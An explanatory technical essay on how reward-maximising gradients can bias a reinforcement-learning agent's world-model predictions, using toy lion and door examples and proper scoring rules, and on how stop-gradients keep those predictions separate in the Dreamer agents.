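# How reward can distort a learned world model, and how stop-gradients keep beliefs separate

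## How an agent learns to predict and to act

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, a number that scores how well things are going. Many such agents also learn a world model, which predicts what the agent will observe next, given the situation and an action. Here, the agent's "beliefs" are these predictions, which other parts of the agent use to judge outcomes and choose actions. Learning to predict and learning to act usually rely on the same procedure and often adjust the same numbers inside a neural network, so the pursuit of reward can bias the predictions toward favorable outcomes and make them less accurate. Engineers often guard against this with a stop-gradient, an operation that lets the acting parts use the world model's output without changing how the model produces it.

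Scott Alexander's *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) uses a lion to show how reward could distort perception. If a person travels to lion country and is mauled, the part of the brain that proposed the trip should lose influence. Reinforcement learning does this by making a plan less likely next time if it turns out worse than expected. But suppose the visual cortex, which processes sight, learned by the same rule. When it recognised a lion, the person would have to run and their day would be ruined. Because that result was worse than expected, the cortex would learn not to recognise lions, and eventually a lion would eat the person. Alexander infers that reward trains the brain's behavioural regions but mostly not its epistemic ones, which need to be accurate. The boundary is fuzzy, since turning one's head to check a yellowish blob is an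 action with an epistemic purpose, and Alexander bases a wider account of motivated reasoning on this.

Some readers objected that a learner which counts all its future reward would prefer to see the lion, because being eaten is far worse than a spoiled afternoon. Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning* by imagining an investor who checks the price of Bitcoin every day and never sells. Green arrows feel good and red ones feel bad, and nothing bad happens later if the investor misreads one. Yet the investor does not begin to see red arrows as green. This is a fair answer to the claim that delayed punishment keeps human sight accurate, though Alexander grants that reward might still shape vision at the level of broad principles. The designer of an artificial agent decides which of its parts learn from reward, whereas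 for brains we have to guess.

### The parts of the agent and the loop they run in

Raw observations are too large to predict easily, so an encoder first compresses each one into a compact summary called the latent state. The survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes an early system that reduced images of 64 by 64 pixels to 32 numbers. A dynamics model then predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action, and a reward model predicts the immediate reward in a given state. Many designs add a decoder, which rebuilds the image from the latent state so that training can compare the rebuilt image with the real one.

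Two further parts use these predictions. The value function, or critic, estimates the total future reward to expect from a state. Its estimate can differ from the reward model's, since a patch of tall grass may bring no immediate reward or pain but still have a low value if lions tend to come out of it. The critic gives later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward k steps away by γ^k, where γ is slightly below 1. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) sets γ at 0.997 for the agent DreamerV3, so a reward 100 steps away keeps about 74 per cent of its weight. The policy, or actor, chooses the action.

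These parts learn in a loop. *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) describes the loop for the first Dreamer agent, and *Optimistic World Models* (Mete, Sheikh and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loop as the general framework for agents of this type.

1. **Collect experience.** The agent acts in the real environment with its current policy and stores the observations, actions and rewards.
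2. **Fit the model.** Training draws stored sequences, asks the world model to predict them, and adjusts it to reduce the errors.
3. **Imagine outcomes.** Starting from a stored situation, the policy picks an action, the dynamics model predicts the next latent state, the reward model scores it, and the policy picks again. DreamerV3 looks 16 steps ahead in this way without taking a single real action.
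4. **Improve the policy.** The critic learns to match the imagined totals, and the policy shifts toward actions that lead to higher ones.

The agent then returns to the real environment with the improved policy and reaches situations that it never reached with the old one, which reveal the model's mistakes. *Vision-Language Agents Can Learn in Their Own Latent Worlds* (2026), which applies the loop to an agent that handles images and text, describes this return as the point where the agent can "revise its beliefs".

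In this loop, the world model learns from what happened, and the policy learns from the model's predictions. A false prediction therefore directly affects behaviour, and only the next round of real experience can expose the error. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) describes this arrangement as a separation between learning how the world works and deciding what to do, which lets an agent keep its model of the environment when the task, and with it the reward, changes. This benefit depends on keeping the two kinds of learning separate during training.

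### Loss, gradient and backpropagation

Every network in the agent has parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. The loss is a single number that measures how badly the network is doing at some objective. For a prediction, it might be the squared difference between the predicted and observed values. The gradient of the loss shows, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Training moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times.

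Backpropagation finds the slopes by working backward from the loss through the calculation that produced it, multiplying the slopes of the individual steps. It computes a slope for every parameter that contributed to the loss, whether that parameter belongs to the encoder or the policy. Training then uses all of these slopes unless the designer intervenes.

In a toy example of what can go wrong, an agent's camera faces a lion. The encoder has one parameter, w, and its latent state z equals w. Here z represents how strongly the agent believes a lion is present, so the correct value is 1, but w is currently 0.8.

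- The prediction loss is (z − 1)². Its slope at 0.8 is 2 × (0.8 − 1) = −0.4, so raising w reduces this loss.
- The critic dislikes lions and values the state at −z. The policy side of the agent is trying to make value high, so its loss is z. The slope is +1, so lowering w reduces this loss.

Suppose each update moves w against the slope by 0.1 times its size. With the prediction loss alone, w rises from 0.8 to 0.84, toward the truth. With the two losses added, the slope is +0.6 and w falls to 0.74. If training continues, w settles at 0.5, where the two slopes are −1 and +1 and cancel. The agent is then only half convinced that the lion is there, even though the lion is in plain view and no observation suggested it was absent.

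The example deliberately makes the conflict as strong as possible. In a real agent, the policy loss also trains the policy's own parameters, and better actions can often reduce that loss substantially. Two losses that share a parameter also don't always favor different values for it. But when they do, ordinary training compromises between them without giving priority to accuracy.

### What a stop-gradient does

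A stop-gradient, written sg, leaves a value unchanged on the forward pass, when the network computes its outputs, so sg(x) = x. On the backward pass, when backpropagation computes slopes, the derivative of sg(x) is zero. In an example from the documentation of JAX, a library for numerical computing, the square of 3 is 9 with or without a stop-gradient around the 3, but the slope is 6 without it and 0 with it.

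In the lion example, suppose the policy side reads sg(z) instead of z. Its loss is still 0.8, but the slope it passes back to w is now zero. Only the prediction loss changes w, which rises to 0.84 on the first step and eventually to 1.

In code, the change is one operation between the latent state and the policy loss:

```
z = encoder(observation)
loss = prediction_loss(z) + policy_loss(policy(z))      # trains policy AND encoder for reward
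loss = prediction_loss(z) + policy_loss(policy(sg(z)))  # trains only the policy for reward
```

The second and third lines are alternatives. Both pass the same latent state to the policy, and in both the policy's own parameters keep learning because they come after the stop. Both also return the same loss, so you cannot tell which version is running from the loss at a given moment. They differ only in how the loss then affects the encoder.

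A stop-gradient changes a function's slopes without changing its values. *Smooth markets* (2020) gives an example with two parameters: f = w₁ · sg(w₂) − (ε/2)(w₁² + w₂²), where sg is the stop-gradient and ε is a small constant. The slope for w₂ is −εw₂, but it would be w₁ − εw₂ without the stop-gradient. The paper remarks that f is "not strictly speaking a function", because a function's values determine its slopes.

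*How I learned to stop worrying and love StopGrads* (Shen, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) explains that updates computed with stop-gradients are "semi-gradients", which may not be the gradient of any loss. In bad cases, training can circle indefinitely without making progress. The paper also shows that many common uses are sound. For a broad class of losses that put the stop-gradient around the target of a prediction, training comes to rest exactly where the prediction matches its target. This class includes a standard method of training value functions. The use in the pseudocode above is simpler. With the stop in place, the encoder's update is the ordinary gradient of the prediction loss, so for any fixed set of data, the policy has no effect on what the encoder learns.

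### Passing through a model and updating it

One of the main ways of training a policy sends a reward gradient through the world model, so a rule that kept such gradients out entirely would be too strict. To improve an action, it helps to know how the outcome would change if the action changed slightly, and a differentiable dynamics model can provide that information.

Suppose the policy has one parameter, θ = 3, which is also the action it takes. The dynamics model has one parameter, m = 2, and predicts an outcome of m × θ = 6. Suppose also that the outcome's value is the outcome itself. Backpropagation from that value gives a slope of 2 for θ, because the model multiplies the action by 2, and a slope of 3 for m.

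The agent can use the first slope and discard the second. It now steps uphill because higher value is better. With a step size of 0.1, θ moves from 3 to 3.2 and the predicted outcome rises to 6.4. The gradient passes through the model to reach the policy, so the model's parameter affects the update but stays at 2.

If the agent also applies the second slope, m moves from 2 to 2.3, and the prediction for the original action rises from 6 to 6.9. Nothing in the data supports this increase. The gradient has changed the model, so the agent now believes that its actions achieve more than they do.

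The position of the stop-gradient therefore matters. Writing sg(m × θ) sets both slopes to zero, which protects the model but also prevents the policy from learning. Writing sg(m) × θ removes only the slope for the model and keeps the slope of 2 for the policy. Programmers can get the same result by freezing the model, or by passing only the policy's parameters to the routine that updates the policy.

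In *Learning to Control an Unstable System with Forward Modeling* (1989), Jordan and Jacobs trained a controller to balance a pole on a moving cart. A second network, the forward model, learned to predict how soon the pole would fall. They trained the controller by sending an error signal backward through the forward model and the action to adjust the controller's weights. The forward model kept learning throughout, but from its own prediction errors. The controller learned to balance the pole in eighteen of twenty runs. Jordan and Jacobs also noticed that, because the action was itself computed from the state, the forward model could in principle predict well while its slopes with respect to the action were meaningless, which would make the error signal passed back to the controller useless too.

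Schmidhuber's *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments* (1990) gave each network a separate objective. The model learned to reduce the difference between predicted and actual inputs, which included "pain" and "pleasure" signals. The controller learned to bring those signals to their desired levels, using gradients computed through the model. The controller's objective did not change the model's weights, either in the version of the algorithm that trained the model first and then fixed its weights or in the version that trained both networks at once.

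When the first Dreamer agent updates its policy, it sends the gradient of estimated value back through the imagined states but changes only the policy's parameters. Hafner and colleagues write, "The world model is fixed while learning behaviors." *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (2026) reports using the model in the same way for continuous actions, such as how hard to push a joystick.

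Other agents send no policy gradient through the dynamics. DreamerV3 makes an imagined action more likely when it turned out better than the critic's estimate, and treats the difference as a constant, so the model only supplies imagined experience. Its successor, Dreamer 4, described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), updates only the small output networks for policy and value during imagination and keeps the large shared network frozen. *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models* (2026) follows the same rule with a normalizing flow as the model.

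Mete and colleagues deliberately depart from the other recent designs by applying a reward gradient to the dynamics model's own parameters, so that it predicts better outcomes than the data alone would support and the agent explores more. Saying that reward gradients "flow through the world model" therefore doesn't establish whether reward changes the agent's beliefs, because that depends on whether the gradients update the world model's parameters.

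More than one kind of reward objective can change those parameters. A reward-prediction gradient changes them to make the agent's reward forecasts more accurate, while a reward-maximisation gradient, like the one in the lion example, changes them to make the forecasts higher, whether or not they are accurate. Both are leaks, meaning reward-related gradients that change the encoder or the dynamics model, but they need not do the same damage. The designer therefore has to decide which objectives, besides predicting observations, should be allowed to change the agent's beliefs.

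## When reward makes a prediction false and when it only shifts attention

Suppose an agent can cross a building by two routes. One goes through a door that is open half the time, at random, and gives a reward of 1 if it is open and 0 if it is shut. The other is a corridor that always gives a reward of 0.6. The door's average reward is 0.5, so the agent should take the corridor. The world model predicts the chance q that the door is open, and the agent takes the door whenever q is above 0.6.

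Reward can act on q through a reward-prediction gradient, a reward-maximisation gradient, or reweighting, which counts some prediction errors more than others because they matter more for decisions. If the model can represent the truth and has plenty of data, accurate reward prediction and reweighting normally leave q at 0.5, while reward maximisation moves it. There are exceptions, some of which can occur even when the loss has no reward term.

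### Losses that the true probability minimises

The usual loss for a probability forecast is the log loss. It equals −log q if the door turns out to be open and −log(1 − q) if it turns out to be shut, so a confident mistake costs a lot. For a door that is open half the time, the average loss is

−0.5 log q − 0.5 log(1 − q).

With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 at q = 0.5, 0.78 at q = 0.7 and 1.20 at q = 0.9. Its slope is −0.5/q + 0.5/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = 0.5, so a model that minimises this loss predicts the true probability.

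Losses with this property are proper scoring rules. A scoring rule sets a penalty that depends on the forecast and the outcome. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) defines a rule as proper if forecasters minimise their expected penalty by reporting the distribution they actually believe, and as strictly proper if any other report gives a higher expected penalty. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) says a proper rule "encourages You to be honest". The log loss is strictly proper, and minimising it is the same as maximum likelihood, the standard way of fitting a probability model. The squared error (q − y)², where y is 1 for an open door and 0 for a shut one, is also strictly proper. Forecasters call it the Brier score, after the meteorologist who proposed it in 1950.

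Some reasonable-looking losses aren't proper. If a door is open 60 per cent of the time, the absolute error |q − y| averages 0.6(1 − q) + 0.4q, or 0.6 − 0.2q. This is lowest at q = 1, so the best-scoring model is certain that the door is open. The false belief comes entirely from the choice of loss, since the calculation doesn't involve reward.

### Forecasting reward accurately

Suppose training now compares the reward the agent expects from the door with the reward it receives. An open door gives a reward of 1 and a closed door gives 0, so the expected reward is q. The squared error between the expected and received rewards is the Brier score, so the reward-prediction gradient pulls q toward 0.5, as the log loss does, and learning from reward in this case does not bias q toward the rewarded outcome.

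A model can forecast reward accurately and still be wrong about the world. For example, a model might predict a half-open door that pays 0.5 every time. No such door exists, but the model's reward forecast is as good as a correct model's, because reward prediction constrains only the average reward, not which events produce it. If the agent also learns to predict its observations with a proper loss, that loss rules out the half-open door. The true probabilities then minimise both losses, so adding the reward-prediction loss doesn't change the best-fitting model's beliefs.

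*Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) identifies an exception in value-aware losses, which train a model to get the value of future states right. In practice, training often draws one random outcome from the model and compares its value with that of the actual outcome. The expected loss then includes the variance of the model's predictions, so the model with the lowest loss varies too little, even when the data cover every situation well. If our door is open 60 per cent of the time, the loss is lowest for a model that always predicts "open". If it is open 40 per cent of the time, the best-scoring model always predicts "shut", so the overconfidence can go in either direction. Voelcker and colleagues correct this by drawing at least two outcomes from the model, estimating the variance from them and subtracting it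 from the loss.

### Counting some errors more than others

A designer might decide that errors about the door matter three times as much as errors about the colour of the carpet. Multiplying the door's log loss by 3 makes its curve steeper, but the lowest point stays at q = 0.5. Waghmare and Ziegel treat two scoring rules as equivalent if they differ only by a positive factor and a term that doesn't depend on the forecast. Each situation can have its own weight, and the best prediction in each is still the true probability, as long as the model can adjust its prediction for each situation separately. Training may reach that prediction sooner where the weight is high.

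This holds only if the weight depends on what the agent knows before the outcome. Suppose the weight is 3 if the door turns out to be open and 1 if it is shut. The average loss is now −1.5 log q − 0.5 log(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.75, so the agent takes the door. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) gives the general rule: if a proper score is multiplied by a weight that varies with the outcome, the best forecast is the true distribution multiplied by the weight and rescaled to sum to one.

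Lerch and colleagues studied public judgements of forecasters, which tend to follow disasters. In a simulation with 10,000 observations, they compared a forecaster who knew the mean of the distribution each observation was drawn from with an "extremist" who added 2.5 to each of those forecasts. Over all the observations, the mean squared error was 0.67 for the informed forecaster and 6.96 for the extremist. Selecting only the observations that turned out above 1.64, roughly the top 5 per cent, made the extremist look more skilled despite its constant bias, with an error of 1.61 against 2.12 for the informed forecaster.

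The choice of training data can distort a world model in the same way. If an agent replays stored trips more often when they earned reward, open doors get extra weight and q rises above 0.5. If it keeps only successful trips, the model learns to predict that the door is always open. This can happen with an ordinary log loss that has no reward term, so there is no reward gradient for a stop-gradient to block.

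A score can emphasise certain outcomes and still be proper. One method that Lerch and colleagues describe scores the details of the forecast inside the region of interest and also the total probability that the forecast puts outside it. A forecaster who exaggerates the chance of a disaster therefore gets a worse score whenever no disaster occurs. With scores of this kind, the informed forecaster again beat the extremist.

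### Pushing predicted reward higher

Now subtract k times q from the log loss, so that predicting an open door earns a bonus. The number k sets the size of the bonus, and the model minimises

−0.5 log q − 0.5 log(1 − q) − kq.

Setting the slope to zero and multiplying through by q(1 − q) gives q − 0.5 = kq(1 − q). With k = 1 this simplifies to q² = 0.5, so q = 0.707. The agent expects 0.707 from the door, so it chooses the door over the corridor's 0.6 and earns 0.5 on average.

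| Bonus k | Believed chance q | Route taken | Average reward earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | corridor | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.525 | corridor | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.618 | door | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.707 | door | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.910 | door | 0.5 |

The belief is false for every k above zero, but the decision changes only when q passes 0.6, at a k of about 0.42. A designer who looks only at the reward earned can therefore miss the effect of a small bonus on the belief. If the corridor paid 0.51, even k = 0.1 would lead the agent to the wrong choice.

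The result extends to any number of outcomes. Let outcome i have true probability pᵢ, predicted probability qᵢ and value Vᵢ. The model minimises −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ − k Σ qᵢVᵢ, where Σ means a sum over all outcomes and the qᵢ must sum to one. Raising qᵢ slightly lowers the log loss at a rate of pᵢ/qᵢ and adds to the bonus at a rate of kVᵢ. At the minimum, moving a little probability from one outcome to another can't help. The combined rate pᵢ/qᵢ + kVᵢ must therefore be the same number, m, for every outcome that ever occurs. Rearranging gives

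qᵢ = pᵢ / (m − kVᵢ),

where m takes the value that makes the probabilities sum to one. For the door with k = 1, m is 1.707. The chance of "open" is 0.5/0.707 = 0.707, and the chance of "shut" is 0.5/1.707 = 0.293.

To find m, multiply the condition pᵢ/qᵢ + kVᵢ = m by qᵢ and add up over the outcomes. This gives m = 1 + k × (the average value that the model expects). When k is small, the model's average is close to the true average, mean V, and the formula becomes approximately

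qᵢ = pᵢ (1 + k(Vᵢ − mean V)).

Reward shifts probability from worse-than-average outcomes to better-than-average ones. For the door with k = 0.1, the approximation gives 0.5 × (1 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.525, which matches the exact answer to three decimal places. Adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the probabilities, but multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as multiplying k by ten. A value of k that is safe in one environment can therefore be far too large in another with bigger rewards.

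The same formula appears in work on choosing actions, where it does no harm. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020) examines AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at board games by searching through possible moves. It proves that this search approximates a policy in which each move's probability is proportional to prior/(α − value), where the prior is the network's initial probability for the move and α corresponds to m. Favoring high-value moves is sensible because the agent controls its moves, and choosing a good one more often makes the good result happen more often. The same formula corrupts a prediction because the agent can't open the door by raising q.

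The exact distortion depends on how the objective measures the gap between model and truth. The log loss amounts to a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are and depends on their order. Reversing the order makes qᵢ proportional to pᵢ times e^(kVᵢ), as the AlphaZero paper shows for policies. For the door, this gives 0.731 at k = 1 and again 0.525 at k = 0.1.

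In *Mismatched No More*, Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) use an objective of this swapped kind to train a model and a policy together. It favors sequences of events that look realistic and have a high return, meaning the total discounted reward. They prove that the best-fitting model gives each sequence a probability proportional to its true probability times its return. If a door were equally likely to be open or shut, and the return were 2 when open and 1 when shut, the model would give the open door a probability of two-thirds. They point out that such a model overestimates the true return if the policy learns from the original rewards. Their policy instead learns from an adjusted reward that penalizes transitions the model makes more likely than they really are. This makes the objective a lower bound on the logarithm of the true expected return. An optimistic model is much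 less dangerous when the part that uses it corrects for the optimism, but an agent that simply compares q with 0.6 makes no such correction.

### Where the distortion is largest

If the true chance is p instead of one half, the condition for the door becomes q − p = kq(1 − q). For small k, the shift is close to kp(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5, where the outcome is hardest to predict. With k = 0.1, a belief of 0.5 rises by 0.025, a belief of 0.9 by 0.009 and a belief of 0.99 by 0.001. When the door is nearly always open or nearly always shut, the log loss rises steeply as q moves away from p, so the reward term shifts q less.

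Larger bonuses move this peak. With k = 1, the solution is exactly q = √p, and the biggest shift takes a true chance of 0.25 to a belief of 0.5. Rare good outcomes can be inflated by a larger factor. A chance of 1 in 100 becomes a belief of 1 in 10, a tenfold increase. This matters if the rare outcome has a large prize, because the agent multiplies the inflated probability by the prize.

Without data, nothing opposes the reward term. Suppose the agent has never tried a second door. That door contributes nothing to the log loss, so the only term left is −kq, which is lowest at q = 1 even if k is one in a million. In a neural network, the prediction for the new door shares parameters with the predictions for familiar doors, so it will usually stop short of certainty. How far it drifts depends on how the network generalises, because there are no observations of the new door to correct it.

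Outcomes that have never occurred can also gain probability in a familiar situation. Suppose the model can also predict a treasure behind the original door, worth 3, which is never there. With k = 1, the best-fitting model gives the treasure a probability of 0.583, the open door 0.25 and the shut door 0.167. The log loss rises because the real outcomes now have less probability, but the bonus outweighs the increase. If the treasure were worth less than 1.707, the earlier value of m, its probability would have stayed at zero. The exponential version of the formula would keep it at zero for any finite worth, because it multiplies the true probability, which is zero, by a finite factor.

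### Bonuses that fade with data and bonuses that persist

The examples so far weigh the bonus against the average loss per observation. Suppose instead that the log losses are added up, while the total bonus stays at 10q however many observations there are. After n observations, the bonus per observation is 10q/n. If half the observations found the door open, then q is 0.707 after 10 observations, 0.525 after 100 and 0.5025 after 1,000. The bias after 1,000 observations is 0.0025, much smaller than the sampling error of about 0.016.

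A fixed total bonus works like a Bayesian prior, the belief a learner holds before seeing any evidence. Minimising the summed log loss minus 10q gives the same answer as starting with a prior proportional to e^(10q) and choosing the most probable q given the data. This prior favours high values of q, but its influence shrinks as evidence accumulates.

If the bonus per observation is fixed, the total bonus grows as fast as the evidence. With k = 1, the agent can try the door 1,000 times, find it shut 500 times and still put the probability at 0.707. More data make its estimate converge on that wrong value. Programmers get a fixed bonus by default, because training code usually averages the prediction loss over a batch of examples and adds other terms with constant coefficients. In the reward-biased maximum likelihood method that Mete and colleagues build on, the bonus per observation shrinks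 to zero, but slowly enough that the total bonus still grows without limit.

### Models that are too small for the truth

The claim that reweighting is harmless assumed that the model could represent the true probabilities. Suppose instead that it has one parameter q for two different doors. Door A is open 20 per cent of the time and door B 80 per cent. With equal weights, the log loss is lowest at the average, q = 0.5, which is wrong about both. With weights of 1 for A and 3 for B, the minimum is the weighted average:

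q = (1 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.8) / (1 + 3) = 0.65.

The model is now closer to the truth about B and further from it about A. *Weighted scoringRules* (2023), which describes software for evaluating forecasts, explains that in general, weighted and unweighted versions of a proper score agree on the best possible forecast but can rank two imperfect forecasts differently. A model with too few parameters can only produce imperfect forecasts, so the weights determine which of them it learns.

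The shared prediction is 0.45 too high for A and 0.15 too low for B, and with weights of 1 and 3 the weighted errors cancel exactly. If the weights were reversed, q would be 0.35. If an open door gave the agent a reward of −1 instead of 1, the shared prediction would still be 0.65, because the weights measure importance and would stay the same. The error is therefore not a bias toward good news. Under reward maximisation, in the earlier example with one door and k = 1, the same change in reward moves q from 0.707 to 0.293, because the bonus now favors a shut door.

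Reweighting a small model's training data can even improve decisions. Suppose the stored data contain both doors equally often, but the agent now meets door B three times as often as door A. It can't tell them apart, and the corridor still gives a reward of 0.6. With equal weights, the agent expects 0.5 from either door, so it always takes the corridor and gets 0.6. With weights of 1 for door A and 3 for door B, it expects 0.65, so it always takes the door and gets 0.65 on average. It does worse on visits to door A, where it gives up a sure 0.6 for an average of 0.2. Reward prediction can shift attention in a similar way when the latent state is too small to hold every detail, since the encoder may keep those that help forecast reward and drop others, such as the colour of the carpet.

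Lacoste-Julien, Huszár and Ghahramani (2011), in *Approximate inference for the loss-calibrated Bayesian*, study the same trade-off in Bayesian statistics. Their example is a nuclear power plant operator who doesn't know the plant's temperature. The evidence supports a distribution with a main peak at a safe temperature and a small second peak near the critical one, which the operator has to approximate with a single bell curve. One standard method fits the main peak and ignores the small one. Another spreads the curve more widely but still underestimates the chance of a meltdown, so the operator keeps the plant running when it would be better to shut it down. A curve chosen for the quality of the resulting decision can describe the temperature less accurately and still lead the operator to shut the plant down. No approximation could lead to a better decision than the exact distribution would,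 if it were available.

That aim resembles reweighting, but the algorithm they propose for it tilts beliefs toward favorable states. It alternates between updating the belief and choosing an action. The belief step multiplies the probability of each state by the utility of the current action in that state. If the agent currently plans to use our original door, and the utilities are 2 for open and 1 for shut, its belief that the door is open becomes two-thirds. The door's average utility is then 1.67 and the corridor's is 1.6, so comparing averages would favor the door. The action step instead compares average logarithms of utility, which are 0.46 for the door and 0.47 for the corridor, and the agent correctly switches to the corridor. As in Eysenbach and colleagues' method, the rule for choosing actions accounts for the tilt in the belief. A simplified version, which Lacoste-Julien and colleagues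 used in their experiments, drops the logarithm and, with it, the guarantee of improvement.

Later work kept the basic idea, which *Variational Bayesian Decision-making for Continuous Utilities* (2019) describes as maximising expected utility under the approximate belief while keeping that belief reasonably close to the exact one. This objective has the same form as the log loss with a bonus in the door example. The justification is that an approximate belief will be wrong somewhere, so its errors should be where they harm decisions least.

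Lacoste-Julien and colleagues' own experiments suggest that it can be better to improve the approximation before adjusting it for costs. They generated 100 artificial classification problems and measured how much worse each method's decisions were than the best possible, on a scale from 0 to 1. In one setting, where a false alarm cost about a fifth as much as a miss, a standard approximation scored 0.0099, and adjusting it for the costs reduced this to 0.0084. Expectation propagation, a method already known to approximate beliefs well in problems of this kind, scored 0.0011 without taking the costs into account.

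## Stop-gradients in the Dreamer agents

Danijar Hafner and colleagues developed the four Dreamer agents between 2019 and 2025. In all four, the gradient that trains the policy to earn more reward normally doesn't update the world model's parameters. Reward still affects the world model, because the encoder or the dynamics model also learns to predict rewards. The table lists the parameters that each loss updates.

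| What the loss does | Dreamer (2019) and DreamerV2 (2020) | DreamerV3 (2023) | Dreamer 4 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts observations and latent states | encoder, dynamics model, decoder | encoder, dynamics model, decoder | tokenizer, then transformer |
| Predicts rewards | reward model, encoder, dynamics model | reward model, encoder, dynamics model | reward head, transformer |
| Imitates recorded actions | not used | not used | policy head, transformer |
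| Fits the critic to imagined returns | critic | critic | value head |
| Fits the critic to stored experience | not used | critic, encoder, dynamics model | not used |
| Raises expected reward | policy | policy | policy head |

In Dreamer 4, the tokenizer serves as the encoder. The dynamics model is a transformer, the type of network used in most language models, and the heads are small output networks attached to it.

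### The first two versions

Hafner and colleagues gave the first Dreamer agent separate parameters for the world model, the policy and the critic. At each training step, the agent updated its world model on 50 stored sequences of 50 steps, then imagined 15 steps ahead from every state in those sequences. The value gradient passed back through the dynamics model but changed only the policy's parameters.

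A policy can learn well from a model it can't alter. On 20 tasks of controlling simulated bodies from images, Dreamer averaged 823 out of 1,000 points after 5 million steps. PlaNet, an earlier agent that learned the same kind of world model but searched for good actions at every step instead of training a policy, averaged 332.

The world model's own loss included a term for predicting reward, so reward already influenced the latent state in 2019. To test whether predicting rewards was enough to train a world model, Hafner and colleagues trained one model to rebuild images, one to match latent states with the images they came from, and one only to predict rewards. Rebuilding images worked best on most tasks, and matching solved about half of the tasks. Predicting rewards alone was not enough. They had argued that it should be enough in principle with a large and varied dataset, but that a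 finite dataset, especially one with rare rewards, gives the model too little to learn from.

DreamerV2 applied the design to Atari video games. In *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020) changed the latent state to 32 variables with 32 possible values each. For continuous control, they again trained the policy by sending the value gradient through the dynamics model. For Atari, they used the method that DreamerV3 later adopted for all tasks, which sends no policy gradient through the dynamics model. They held the world model fixed during policy training in both cases, so its isolation doesn't depend on how the policy learns.

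### Removing reward gradients or image gradients

The most detailed test of what shapes a Dreamer agent's latent state also used DreamerV2. Hafner and colleagues trained it on 55 Atari games with a stop-gradient between the latent state and the reward model. The reward model still learned to predict reward from the latent state, but its gradients could not change the encoder or dynamics model that produced that state. In a separate run, they put the stop-gradient before the image decoder instead. In a copy of the DreamerV2 code on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and code, the `grad_heads` setting lists the output networks whose gradients may enter the latent state.

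They counted two scores as tied if they were within 5 per cent of each other.

| Gradient stopped | Games improved | Games worsened | Games tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward prediction | 15 | 22 | 18 |
| Image reconstruction | 3 | 51 | 1 |

Without image gradients, the agent barely learned. To summarize performance, Hafner and colleagues prefer to divide the score on each game by the human world record, cap the result at 1 and average over the games. On this measure, the full agent scored 0.25, the agent without reward gradients 0.24, and the agent without image gradients 0.01.

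The small difference between 0.25 and 0.24 is consistent with the counts. If stopping reward gradients had no effect and each of the 37 untied games were a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as 22 to 15 would occur about a third of the time. The average score relative to a professional gamer's fell from 11.33 to 6.18, but a few games on which the gamer did badly dominate that average. Removing a normalisation step unrelated to reward cut it to 5.95 and left the capped average at 0.25.

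Hafner and colleagues suggest that performance improved on some games because a latent state that isn't tuned to past rewards generalises better to new situations. But they also report that DreamerV2 did poorly at Video Pinball, and they suspect that the image loss did little to make the encoder represent the ball, which occupies a single pixel. Image reconstruction gives large objects more weight than small ones. A reward-prediction gradient could in principle correct this, because the ball's position helps to predict the score.

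These experiments concern the reward-prediction gradient. Neither run let the policy's gradient into the world model, so the results can't show how much DreamerV2 gains from keeping it out. The experiments also measured game scores, which can stay the same while predictions get worse. This happened in the door example when the bonus was too small to change the agent's route.

### The three world-model losses in DreamerV3

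DreamerV3 first appeared in 2023, and *Nature* published a version in 2025 as *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*. It used one set of training settings for more than 150 tasks. In the 2023 paper, Hafner and colleagues give the world model three losses:

```
prediction     = −log p(image) − log p(reward) − log p(episode continues)
dynamics       = max(1, KL[ sg(encoder's state) ‖ dynamics model's forecast ])
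representation = max(1, KL[ encoder's state ‖ sg(dynamics model's forecast) ])

total = 1 × prediction + 1 × dynamics + 0.1 × representation
```

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions. The encoder's state is a distribution over latent states computed using the current image, and the forecast is the distribution the dynamics model predicts without that image.

The dynamics and representation losses have the same value and differ only in where the stop-gradient is placed. Suppose the latent state records whether the randomly opening door from the previous section is open. The encoder gives "open" a probability of 0.9 after an image of an open door and 0.1 after an image of a shut door. The dynamics loss holds these probabilities fixed and adjusts the forecast. Over many visits, the best forecast is their average, 0.5, which is also the true probability that the door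 is open. In this respect the dynamics loss works like the log loss, with the encoder's output in place of the observed outcome.

The representation loss holds the forecast fixed at 0.5 and moves the encoder's 0.9 toward it. This makes the latent state easier to predict but less informative about the door, which is why the loss has a small weight of 0.1. The prediction loss counteracts this, because the decoder can't draw the door correctly unless the latent state contains whether it is open. Both KL losses switch off when the divergence falls below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits), so that the model doesn't keep simplifying its latent state once the forecasts are good.

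None of these losses favors high rewards. The reward term produces a reward-prediction gradient, and DreamerV3 limits its size. The reward model spreads probability over a fixed set of reward values and is trained like a classifier to put that probability on the values nearest the true reward. The loss depends on the probabilities, not on the size of the values, so a reward of 1,000 doesn't send a gradient a thousand times larger into the encoder than a reward of 1 does. By contrast, the bonus for predicted reward in the previous section grew with the size of the rewards.

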